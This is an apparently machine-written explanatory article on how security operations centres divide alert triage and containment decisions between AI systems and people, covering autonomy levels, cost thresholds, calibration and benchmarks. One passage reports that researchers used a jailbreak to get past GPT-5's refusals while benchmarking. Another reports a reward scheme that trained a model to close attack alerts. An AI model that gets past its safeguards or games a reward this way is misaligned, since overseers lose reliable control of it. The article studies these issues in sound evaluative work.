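# Human-in-the-loop design for AI security: which decisions people should keep and how to make their review work

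## What human-in-the-loop means in security work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice from a detector that some activity may be an attack. People used to read these alerts one at a time. AI systems now sort many of them, investigate some and, in some organisations, act on what they find, for example by cutting a computer off from the network. Human-in-the-loop design means choosing which of those steps must wait for a person's decision and what that person needs to see to decide well.

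The pressure to automate comes largely from the volume of alerts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives the example of a mid-sized organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each. That is 750 hours of work a day, or nearly 94 analysts on eight-hour shifts without breaks. The paper argues for AI assistance and was sponsored by TandemTrace, but the arithmetic is easy to check. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

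### The path of an alert

Hubbard (2026) divides the work of every SOC into five stages: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating those that matter and responding to real threats. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert at a large university's SOC that shows how these stages connect.

A Windows computer on the university's network made an encrypted connection to a public website that tells visitors their own internet address. The site is harmless, but programs that steal data use such sites to report where their victim is. During collection, software copied a record of the connection into a searchable store of logs without anyone looking at it. A detector then flagged the connection because it matched a signature, a fixed pattern. Other detectors use machine learning to spot departures from normal behaviour.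 In detection, people mainly write and tune the rules.

Another layer of AI often sits between the detector and the analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of this layer. Some systems suppress alerts that look harmless, others rank the remaining alerts or join related ones into one incident, and language models (AI systems that read and write text) help analysts interpret the result. Suppression deserves particular care because it happens before any analyst sees the queue, so a later reviewer cannot catch an attack that the filter has removed.

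Triage is the decision whether to close an alert, investigate it or escalate it, and the SOC records the outcome as a disposition such as "malicious" or "benign". Junior, or tier 1, analysts usually do this work. At the university, analysts looked up the outside address in reputation services, searched the logs for the computer that had contacted it, traced that computer's hardware address and then found the owner. Banstola and colleagues built an AI "Companion" that runs these searches and drafts the report. It drafted a verdict of "malicious" for the Windows computer, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The alert had linked to a sample of a data-stealing program as background documentation, and the draft treated the sample as if it had been found on the computer.

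If the evidence had pointed to an intrusion, a more senior analyst would have investigated how the intruder got in, what else they reached, and which accounts were affected. AI can correlate logs and reconstruct a likely attack path at this stage, while people supply local knowledge, such as whether an administrator had scheduled the odd-looking maintenance. The next step is containment, which means limiting the attack by, for example, isolating the computer or disabling an account. The university's Companion could only read data, so a person had to carry out any containment. Many other SOCs run response software that carries out prepared sequences of such actions, with or without a person's approval.

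### Precision, recall and base rate

Most alerts are false alarms, even from good detectors. Explaining why requires three measures. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector or reviewer catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks.

Suppose a network produces 10,000 events a day, of which 5 are attacks (a base rate of 0.05%). A detector that catches 99% of attacks (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events would flag about 5 attacks and 100 harmless events. Analysts would therefore receive about 105 alerts a day, of which about one in twenty would be real, a precision of just under 5%. Perfect recall would hardly change the precision, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms and raise precision to about one in three.

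Accuracy alone is a poor guide under these conditions. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.95% of the events but miss every attack. Similarly, a reviewer who closed all 105 alerts as benign would be right about 95% of the time but miss all five attacks.

Real queues can be far more lopsided than the example. Ndichu and colleagues report that in the single SOC measured in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, led back to true attacks. The rest are not all detector errors, because they include failed attempts and correct reports of things the organisation has chosen to tolerate, such as old software it cannot yet replace. A SOC therefore has to decide what counts as an attack before it can measure its own precision. This may partly explain why published shares of "false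 positives" vary so much. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, by Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), cites figures of 80%, 90% and 99%.

### In the loop, on the loop and full autonomy

With a human in the loop, the AI waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while a person supervises and can intervene. Under full autonomy, nobody watches individual cases as the AI acts, but people set policy and audit the results. The practical difference between the first two is that when the analyst is away from the screen, an in-the-loop system waits and an on-the-loop system still acts.

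Mohsin and colleagues offer a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the standard for self-driving cars. The last column below gives the usual name for each arrangement, which sometimes differs from theirs.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does | Autonomy score | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Reads logs and responds by hand | About 0 | Manual work |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Makes every decision | 0.2–0.4 | Decision support |
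| 2 | Prepares a response and waits before critical actions, such as isolating an important server | Approves or rejects | 0.4–0.6 | Human in the loop |
| 3 | Carries out defined tasks, such as blocking an address or isolating a computer | Supervises, and steps in on uncertain or novel cases | 0.7–0.8 | Human on the loop |
| 4 | Hunts for threats, contains them, starts recovery and updates its own detection models | Audits periodically and sets policy | 0.9–1.0 | Full autonomy |

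Their labels can mislead a reader who knows the common usage. They call level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop", although the analyst at that level is a supervisor, and they class level 2, where the AI waits for approval, as human on the loop. Two organisations can both claim to keep a human in the loop and mean different things, so a policy is safer if it describes the action and the approval in full.

The autonomy score comes from a formula, A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T). C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust the system has earned, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights. Take C = 0.5, R = 0.8 and weights of 0.5. With trust at 0.2 the score is 0.48, which is level 2. With trust at 0.6 it rises to 0.74, which is level 3. The formula sensibly gives less autonomy for riskier and more complex tasks, and more to systems with a good track record. But at T = 1 the second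 term is zero, so the formula grants full autonomy at any level of risk. That is hard to accept for an action such as shutting down a payment system, where one mistake does as much damage after a thousand correct decisions as before them.

Mohsin and colleagues also define human involvement as H = 1 − A, where A is autonomy. A single number like this describes one task better than a whole system. The university's Companion, for example, is highly autonomous in gathering evidence, choosing its own searches and running an entire investigation unaided, but it cannot act on that evidence by closing a ticket or taking action on a computer.

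Human approval before the AI acts appears to be the most common arrangement. *Cybersecurity Operations* is a survey by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security products. In two groups of practitioners it surveyed, around 60% said the AI in their SOC can act with human approval, about a quarter said it only recommends actions, and 9% said it can act independently.

### The judgements at stake

Decisions that depend on intent are especially hard to hand over because the recorded action may not reveal why someone took it. An intruder who opens a hidden tunnel out of a network can leave much the same trace as a student experimenting with one. Decisions involving social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into granting access, money or information, are also especially hard to hand over, because the logs may show an authorised employee doing something the employee is allowed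 to do.

Strategic decisions involve trade-offs between security and the organisation's other aims, and a named person is accountable for them. A hospital deciding whether to take its booking system offline during a ransomware attack (in which criminals lock up data and demand payment) has to consider patients as much as computers. Mohsin and colleagues assign high-level decisions during such incidents to a fourth tier of staff, above the analysts who triage, investigate and hunt for threats.

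### How analysts use language models

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of analysts' everyday use of language models, though its data are already a little old. It examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, and in these an analyst typically supplied a line of code from an alert and asked what it did. In another 22%, analysts asked for help with writing, such as a clearer incident description, and 11% dealt with scripts and search patterns. Three quarters of the multi-step conversations contained only two or three queries.

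Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. But analysts may also have asked for few verdicts because the model had little information to judge a live case with. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Participation was voluntary, one analyst wrote roughly 600 of the queries, and the study did not measure whether anyone decided faster or better.

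*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students spent six months in a multinational company's security operations center (SOC) and built three AI tools with its staff. One drafted analyses of an incident's root cause, and another wrote searches for the log system. The third looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security platform and drafted an email to each owner for the analyst to edit or send. The early version of the search tool filled its queries with generic or invented values because analysts had no convenient way to give it an alert's details. Analysts used it more after the students added a separate field for logs and the analysts contributed examples from their own work.

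Analysts at the company treated the output as provisional. They asked whether they could check it quickly, whether it stayed consistent from one case to the next, and whether checking it took more effort than it saved. Company policy also limited the third tool, which stayed partly manual because the students never obtained approval for the model to query internal systems by itself. Hahn and colleagues did not measure performance under controlled conditions. Their evidence is about adoption and comes from 18 participants at one firm.

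In the university study, the Companion gave a verdict, which GPT-4's users had rarely asked for. Banstola and colleagues compared its drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Analysts kept all or part of the text on 91% of the tickets. They agreed with the verdict on 67% and kept the recommended action on 69%. On the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommendation and filed the case as needing no action, often leaving the rest of the draft intact. They never added a stronger action.

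How much analysts used the Companion depended on how easily they could check its evidence. In the first four weeks they ran only three tickets through it, because its text might misreport what a search had returned. The researchers then added screenshots of the source pages, which separate software captured, so the model could not invent them. Over the following weeks, use rose to a peak of 65% of the SOC's tickets in one week, and one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The researchers estimated the time saved at 30 to 50% for the three heaviest users, but this relies on the analysts' memory of how long manual work takes, and the recorded times for one of the three are ambiguous.

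None of this establishes how often the Companion, or the analysts, were right. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests five ways of organising an AI agent's investigation, describes reliable first-tier triage by such agents as still largely underexplored. At the university, analysts chose which tickets to run and read the draft before they decided, so their agreement with it is not an independent check. They caught errors, including a web address that the Companion had made up. But most of their corrections to its verdicts were towards "benign", and the study's counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, which the low base rate makes plausible, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict over contrary evidence, would have produced the same record.

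## Deciding which decisions people keep

A SOC has to start by listing the individual decisions it makes, because categories like "triage" and "response" are too broad to hand to an AI or reserve for people. For example, isolating an office laptop and isolating the server that takes customers' payments are both containment, but isolating the laptop by mistake interrupts one employee's work for an hour, while isolating the server by mistake stops all sales. The list should include decisions that few people notice, such as a standing rule that suppresses a whole type of alert.

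### Sorting the decisions

Who should make a decision depends partly on whether someone can reverse it, and how quickly. Reconnecting a laptop that was taken off the network takes minutes, but wiping it permanently destroys the evidence on it. The number of people or systems affected also matters. So does the time available, because a person's approval only helps if it arrives before the attacker has done the damage.

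The fourth property is whether the AI can read the evidence that settles the case. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspected data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who has not seen the backup schedule. A more capable model would make the same mistake without the schedule, so the SOC has to either give the model the missing data or leave the decision with someone who knows the answer.

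The last property is who is responsible for the outcome. A chief information security officer (CISO) in the same study asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. An organisation should settle this before automating a decision, because the person responsible also needs the authority to switch the automation off.

The table applies these questions to eight decisions at an invented retailer. Another organisation would fill in some of the cells differently.

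| Decision | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected? | Time available | Can the AI read the deciding evidence? | Who answers for it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs about an alert | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Minutes | Yes | SOC shift lead | AI acts alone |
| Close a low-risk alert as benign | Yes, if anyone looks again | Nobody, or the whole firm if it was an attack | Hours | Often not | SOC shift lead | AI closes within fixed limits, people check a sample |
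| Suppress all future alerts of one type | The rule yes, the missed attacks no | Anyone a later attack hits | Days | No, it depends on what the firm tolerates | Head of detection | Person decides |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, in minutes | One employee | Minutes | Usually | SOC shift lead | AI acts, person supervises |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Yes, in minutes | One employee | Minutes | Partly, since travel may explain an odd login | SOC manager | AI acts on strong evidence, person can restore access |
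| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, but systems that rely on it may fail | Many teams | Minutes | Partly | Head of IT | Person approves |
| Isolate the payment server | The connection yes, the lost sales no | All customers | Minutes | Partly | Head of operations | Person approves |
| Wipe and rebuild a computer | No | One employee and the investigation | Hours or days | Partly | Incident lead | Person decides |

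Adding the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can outweigh four good ones. Wiping a computer affects only one employee and leaves plenty of time to decide, but a person should still make the decision because the wipe can't be undone.

Decisions are hard to assign when they have wide effects and must be made quickly. If the payment server comes under attack at three in the morning, "person approves" only works if someone with the authority to approve is awake. The retailer can pay for an on-call manager, or let the AI take a smaller step in the meantime, such as blocking the suspicious connection. Shutting down the whole business is a strategic decision for executives and does not belong in the SOC's table.

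### A threshold for automatic containment

For containment, a little arithmetic shows when speed is worth the risk of skipping review. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Let H be the harm the organisation avoids by acting now instead of after review, and D the damage it does by acting wrongly. Acting at once has an expected gain of p·H and an expected loss of (1 − p)·D, so the AI should act without review when

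p·H > (1 − p)·D

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(H + D) > D. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = D / (D + H)

If wrongly isolating the laptop would cost $200 in lost work, and waiting for review would let a real attacker do another $20,000 of harm, the threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. If wrongly isolating the payment server would cost $500,000, and waiting would let a real attacker do another $50,000 of harm, the threshold is 500,000 / 550,000, or about 91%. An alert with a 50% chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop immediately, but a person should review the alert before the server is isolated.

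These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but even large errors would not change the ranking. The laptop's threshold would still be only 9% if its D were ten times higher, and the server's would still be 83% if its H doubled.

H is easy to overstate because it covers only the harm done during the wait, not the rest of the attack. If an analyst can answer within a minute, H for the laptop might be $500, and the threshold rises to 200 / 700, or about 29%. So isolating the same laptop might need approval during office hours but not at night. D also depends on how long a mistake lasts, so more automatic action is acceptable if employees have a quick way to get reconnected.

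The formula assumes the reviewer is always right. In practice, reviewers miss some attacks, and acting at once also avoids the harm from those. They also approve some wrongful isolations, and review does not prevent the damage from those. Both kinds of error lower the threshold, so a fair comparison must include the reviewers' error rates as well as the AI's.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies a formula of the same form to a different choice, whether to escalate an alert or close it. The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the SOC should escalate every alert with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being real. A default cut-off of 50% would close many alerts worth investigating.

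In a simulation on a public dataset of network traffic, with no human analysts, the rule reportedly cut cost-weighted losses by orders of magnitude. But the simulated analysts in the worse-performing condition used both uncalibrated scores and a higher cut-off of 70%, so much of the gain may come from the lower cut-off alone.

### Calibration and the limit on reviews

The formula requires a probability, but AI systems report a confidence score. The score can be used as that probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the cases it scores at 90% turn out to be attacks. Suppose an AI reports 95% for the payment server, but only 60% of the alerts it scores that highly are real. Isolating the server at once then has an expected gain of $30,000 and an expected loss of $200,000, even though the score was above the threshold.

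Calibration can also fail when a system moves from testing to a live queue. Suppose the developers calibrated it on data in which half the cases were attacks. A score of 90% then means the evidence is nine times as likely to come from an attack as from harmless activity. In a queue where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, which is slightly below even the laptop's threshold.

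The confidence a language model outputs with its answer is a particularly weak basis for action. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained small models to triage alerts and found that they output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because every training example had that figure. Two commercial models did somewhat better in Canale's tests, with Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

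A SOC can build a better estimate by grouping past alerts by the system's score, counting how many in each group were attacks, and repeating the count when the mix of alerts changes. The outcomes have to come from full investigations, because a disposition that an analyst copied from the AI can't show whether the AI was right. Canale suggests taking the confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training, but does not test the idea.

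A limit on reviews also lowers the threshold for acting at once. When a team can review only 50 alerts a day, each review displaces another. If the displaced review is worth λ, sending an alert to a person has an expected cost of p·H + λ, while acting at once still costs (1 − p)·D, so the threshold becomes (D − λ) / (D + H). If λ is $100, the laptop's threshold halves, from about 1% to 0.5%, while the server's hardly changes. Scarce reviews should therefore go to servers before laptops.

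The same limit makes it reasonable to close more alerts without review. Let F be the full harm of an attack that nobody ever contains. Closing an alert has an expected cost of p·F, which is less than the cost of a review when p is below λ / (F − H). If F for the laptop is $50,000, that threshold is 100 / 30,000, or 0.33%. The AI would close laptop alerts below 0.33%, isolate the laptop above 0.5% and send alerts in between to a person. With unlimited reviewers, a person would see everything below 1%. Some systems learn from past cases when to pass one to a person, which is called learned deferral, but the same costs apply.

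### Automatic containment in a simulated company

Canale compared reviewed and automatic containment in a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 343 managed devices and 35 log sources, which together produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage. The study is a preprint, and Canale, its only author, also wrote the design it tests.

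The containment experiment covered 73 attack cases. Under one policy, a simulated person reviewed every alert. Under another, a language model judged each alert first. If the model called an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the system isolated the computer or account at once. If the model confidently called it benign, the system closed the alert. All other alerts went to a person.

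| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic policy took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer responding to an incident. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced the total to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them mistaken.

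Neither policy could have contained all 73 attacks, because the detectors raised alerts on only 39. The simulation probably overstates how well human reviewers would do. It gives them realistic delays, drawn from a working-hours pattern, but its description mentions no errors of judgement. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so the automatic policy was not necessarily 20 minutes faster on any given attack.

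About 88% of the automatic actions were correct, or 91% under the stricter rule. That is easily accurate enough to justify automatic action on the laptop in the earlier example, but on the payment server it would roughly break even at best. The share of correct actions would probably be lower in a real SOC, because the two-day simulations contained about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, more than a real SOC would normally see.

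The automatic policy missed attacks mostly because it closed their alerts. In separate tests on the same run, Canale let a language model triage every alert. This cut false positives by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around 3. But it also left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31–44%) with no open alert, so no analyst would have seen them. Google's Gemini 4 left 12, and a smaller, cheaper Gemini model left 17.

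The closures also account for most of the labour saved. The queue held 76 alerts a day. The automatic policy acted on about 16 of them and sent 6 to a person. If each action dealt with one alert, the model closed the other 54 without human review. A SOC that let the AI isolate computers but had people review all the remaining alerts would still need about 60 reviews a day.

### A fixed policy in front of the model

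Canale responded by restricting what the model may close, based on a risk score that ordinary software computes before the model sees anything. Each suspicious signal about a computer, account or service has a weight w between 0 and 1, and raises the risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Signals of 0.5 and 0.6 together give a risk of 0.8, and another signal of 0.5 raises it to 0.9. Signals from rules that fire often count for less. Some of the risk spreads to linked accounts and machines, and the risk halves every six hours.

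Three fixed rules then determine the model's authority:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, go straight to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model examines the rest, and can close an alert only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale tested this arrangement with Gemini 4 on three simulated worlds, then on three new ones generated after the settings were fixed. It also included a count limited to attack types that had not been used to tune the detection rules.

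| Test | Attacks that reached analysts | False positives a day | Detected attacks the model erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three worlds | 127 of 209 (61%) | 5.8 | 0 |
| Three fresh worlds | 124 of 216 (57%) | 5.8 | 4 |
| Held-out attack types in the original worlds | 14 of 81 (17%) | Same runs as the original | 0 |

On the original worlds, the detectors alone produced 17.8 false positives a day, so the model removed two thirds of them without losing an attack. But it could have lost only 25 of the 127 detected attacks, because the other 102 went to analysts regardless of its verdict. The model lost four attacks on the fresh worlds, which shows that losing none on the original worlds was partly luck.

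Applying the policy before the model runs, instead of checking the model's answer afterwards, changed no decisions, but it saved 19% of the model calls and got the riskiest alerts to analysts sooner. The confidence rule mattered more, because without it Gemini 4 would have erased four attacks on the original worlds.

Better detection mattered most. In one world, 37% of attacks survived triage when Gemini 4 reviewed alerts from a simpler detection system, compared with 67% when the detection system linked evidence across accounts and machines. The linking also produced several alerts for most attacks. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but at least one other alert for each of those attacks stayed open. A SOC where attacks tend to raise only one alert would not have that protection.

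No approval step can catch an attack that never produces an alert. The arrangement found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of the held-out types, and the model did not cause the difference. The 67 attacks it missed produced no alerts, so a person who reviewed the entire queue would have missed them too. Some of the analyst time that automation frees should therefore go to searching for attacks that no detector has flagged. Detection was also poor on the study's only real enterprise logs, login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Canale's systems found staged attacks only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day.

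Training can also build a bad threshold into a model without anyone choosing it. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point and sending it to review earned nothing. Closing an attack lost 1 point and sending it to review earned 0.5. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, closing scores an average of 1 − 2p and review scores an average of 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%, a threshold few SOCs would knowingly choose.

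In all six training runs with this kind of reward, the model wrongly closed 43–86% of alerts about unfamiliar attack types, up from 36% before training. Canale treats the reward as a likely cause but could not prove it. Two of the runs used a fivefold penalty for closing an attack, which helped in only one.

### What current benchmarks add

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, which tests the decision to close or escalate an alert in more realistic conditions. An AI agent receives one alert and must choose how to search the surrounding logs before it decides. The sample contains 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, and 225 of them relate to an attack. Using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the five investigation methods missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

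The agents often treated a failed search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct, a common method that uses each search result to choose the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Asking a model to check its own work made the results worse. In one method, the check corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. Four of the five methods also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody checks the closed alerts.

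The researchers then built AIDA, a system that addresses these faults. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third judges. The judge accepts "benign" only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search has been thorough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

That is a large improvement, but the sample is easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A filter chosen with hindsight to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts, slightly more than AIDA did, with no false alarms. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary agents fail on simple cases than that AIDA would succeed on hard ones. Requiring stronger evidence before closing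 an alert is still worth copying, and a SOC can write that into its procedures whichever AI it uses.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 AI models on the longer investigations that follow triage. Their benchmark, SIABENCH, contains 25 incidents taken from platforms that train junior analysts, with 229 questions such as which address scanned the network or which file the victim opened. The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. On memory forensics, which reconstructs an attack from a copy of a computer's memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 87% on easy incidents and 33% on hard ones.

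These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. But the benchmark supplies the questions, which an analyst has to think of in a real incident. Some of the material also triggered policy-violation errors in GPT-5, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to finish the tests. A SOC that relies on an AI during an attack needs someone ready to take over when the AI refuses.

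SIABENCH also has a triage set of 135 alerts, of which 80 are false alarms and 55 are real attacks. Because 41% of the alerts are attacks, a good score on the set would be weak evidence of precision in a live queue.

An AI that can only answer "malicious" or "benign" has to guess when it lacks enough evidence. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) also let the model answer "uncertain" or "requires further investigation", which triggered one more round of searches. The models were more accurate with this workflow than without it. The test used logs from one web server, in periods with and without an attack, so it is better evidence for the design than for any particular accuracy figure. In practice, an "uncertain" answer only helps if the alert then goes to a person for review.

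### What practitioners would hand over

The practitioners in the study by Thurner and colleagues divided decisions between people and models much as these results suggest. They were glad to delegate language tasks: drafting incident reports, summarising current threat news and explaining logs from unfamiliar equipment. Some of their SOCs already used language models for this. Most practitioners rejected the models for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis. For triage, a majority wanted the model to assist but not decide.

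The analysts disagreed about automatic response. One thought it too risky. Another argued that delay was more dangerous, and said that if an account is locked by mistake, "the admin can unlock it the next day." The two views are compatible if they concern different actions. Locking an account has a low D, at least when the account belongs to an ordinary employee, so the threshold formula would let the AI do it on modest evidence.

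Most participants considered missed attacks worse than false alarms and wanted language models to err on the side of raising an alert. They worried more about staff relying too much on the models than about the models making up facts. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been right so far, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody agreed to delegate. A written list of the decisions people keep helps because the SOC can compare it with what its staff do.

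The interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, record opinions that may reflect older models. Participants volunteered for a study about language models, and most worked in Western Europe. They also described more safeguards than they had. Almost all mentioned connecting the model to the organisation's own documents to prevent errors, but only one reported doing it.

### The case for acting at machine speed

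Supporters of autonomous response point out that attackers automate too. Malware can spread through a network while an analyst is still reading the alert, and an organisation without a night shift may take hours to respond. CISOs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues called automation essential because of the number of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of the response to one account logging in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

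Many of the people who make this case would profit from it. Darktrace, for example, sells products that respond to attacks automatically, and its survey suggests that most of that market is still open. The CISO with the automated login response works in a managed SOC, which monitors other organisations for a fee and earns more when it needs fewer analyst hours. The analyst who preferred a locked account to a delay works for an in-house SOC and has no obvious commercial stake. A commercial interest is a reason to ask for measured error rates, though it does not make the argument wrong. The interviews give no error rates for the automated login response.

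In Canale's figures, automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster than human review on the 17 attacks it stopped, saving roughly 340 minutes of attacker activity, but it contained 15 fewer attacks. By a rough calculation that assumes harm builds up steadily, automatic containment is better only if an uncontained attack does less harm than about 23 minutes of attacker activity, which is implausible when an intruder stays for weeks.

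The result is different for attacks that do nearly all their damage in the first few minutes. If ransomware can encrypt a file server in ten minutes, containment after 28.7 minutes achieves very little, and the calculation should not credit human review for it. The case for acting quickly is strong for these attacks, and it applies to actions with a low D, such as isolating one laptop or blocking one connection.

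Speed is a reason to let an AI contain an attack without asking a person, but not to let it close an alert, since a harmless alert does no damage while it waits. Products and policies often combine automatic containment with automatic closing, as Canale's automatic policy did, and a buyer should ask for the error rate of each separately. A SOC could let the AI isolate laptops at once but have a person review every alert the AI would close, or at least every one above a fixed level of risk. Canale recommends automatic action only for confident, narrowly limited cases, but did not measure how many attacks that combination would contain.

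## Judging intent when the activity looks the same

A detector works from a record of what happened, such as which account ran a program, on which computer and when. If an administrator and an intruder with the administrator's stolen password leave the same record, the detector has to classify both the same way, even though their intent differs.

### A limit of the record, not of the model

Suppose 100 alerts in a year have identical records, and 2 of them are attacks. A classifier that flags this record catches both attacks but raises 98 false alarms, and one that ignores it misses both attacks. One that flags 30% of the cases at random will, on average, flag 30% of the attacks and 30% of the harmless cases. None of these classifiers separates the attacks from the rest. No model can do better than report the correct probability, 2%, which the organisation can then compare with its threshold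 to choose how to handle the alerts.

If p(x) is the share of cases with record x that are attacks, any classifier that sees only x has an error rate on those cases of at least p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller. Here that minimum is 2%, and a classifier reaches it by labeling every case harmless, which means it misses every attack.

A better model or more training data would remove many other errors, such as when a model misreads a command, overlooks a known malicious file, or estimates p(x) at 20% because it has seen too few examples. More examples of the same fields would not lower the limit, but a new kind of evidence could. For example, the backup schedule would have lowered it for the language model that mistook nightly backups for data theft.

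A SOC can estimate whether its detector needs a better model or more evidence. It takes past alerts that looked alike but turned out differently after a full investigation, removes everything except the fields the detector had, and asks its best analysts to sort them. If the analysts succeed, a better model probably could too. If they do no better than chance, the SOC should probably spend its money on connecting another source of evidence.

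### A new service on ten servers

In an invented case, a new service appears on ten of a company's servers between 02:10 and 02:25. A service is a program that runs in the background and usually starts with the computer. Administrators install services to monitor or update machines, and intruders install them to keep their access after a restart. The log shows that this one was installed from an engineer's administrator account. The file has no known malicious history, which is true of most software a company writes for itself.

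The analyst first looks for a change ticket, the record in which staff request and approve planned work. A ticket helps only if it covers the same ten servers, file and hours, and if someone else approved it before the work began. If it lists only eight of the servers, the other two installations remain unexplained.

The reviewer next checks the on-call rota, the list of who is on duty outside office hours. An engineer called out to fix a failure may not have had time to write a ticket, but one who is on holiday has no obvious reason to be installing software at two in the morning.

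Finally, the analyst calls the engineer on the number in the staff directory. Before describing the alert, the analyst asks what the engineer changed that night, because a sleepy engineer might just say yes to "Did you install this on ten servers?"

The table shows how much each finding could matter if 2% of such alerts are attacks through a stolen account. The percentages are invented, and each row takes the earlier findings as given.

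| Finding | How often it occurs in legitimate work | How often it occurs with a stolen account | Probability of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching ticket | 10% | 95% | 16% |
| The engineer was not on call | 20% | 80% | 44% |
| The engineer denies doing it | 1% | 95% | 99% |

The first row starts from odds of 2 to 98. A missing ticket is 9.5 times as common in attacks, so the odds become 19 to 98, a probability of 16%. The other rows repeat the step.

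A matching ticket would instead lower the probability to about 0.1%, and 90% of the legitimate cases would have one. A single search would therefore clear most of the harmless alerts, and an AI with access to the ticket system could run it. But on these figures it would also clear one attack in twenty, perhaps because the intruder chose a night when similar work was planned, so the ticket has to match the file and the servers as well as the date.

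The analyst can limit the damage before the call. Nothing depended on the new service the day before, so stopping it by mistake usually does little harm, and at 16% the threshold for automatic containment would often allow it. Stopping an emergency repair could do more harm, which is another reason to check the rota first.

These checks establish whether the engineer did the work and whether the company authorised it, but not why the engineer wanted to do it. A dishonest engineer could file the ticket, work the night shift and truthfully confirm the installation. Catching that engineer would require an approver who understood the change, or someone who compared the installed program with the one described in the ticket.

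### Malicious insiders

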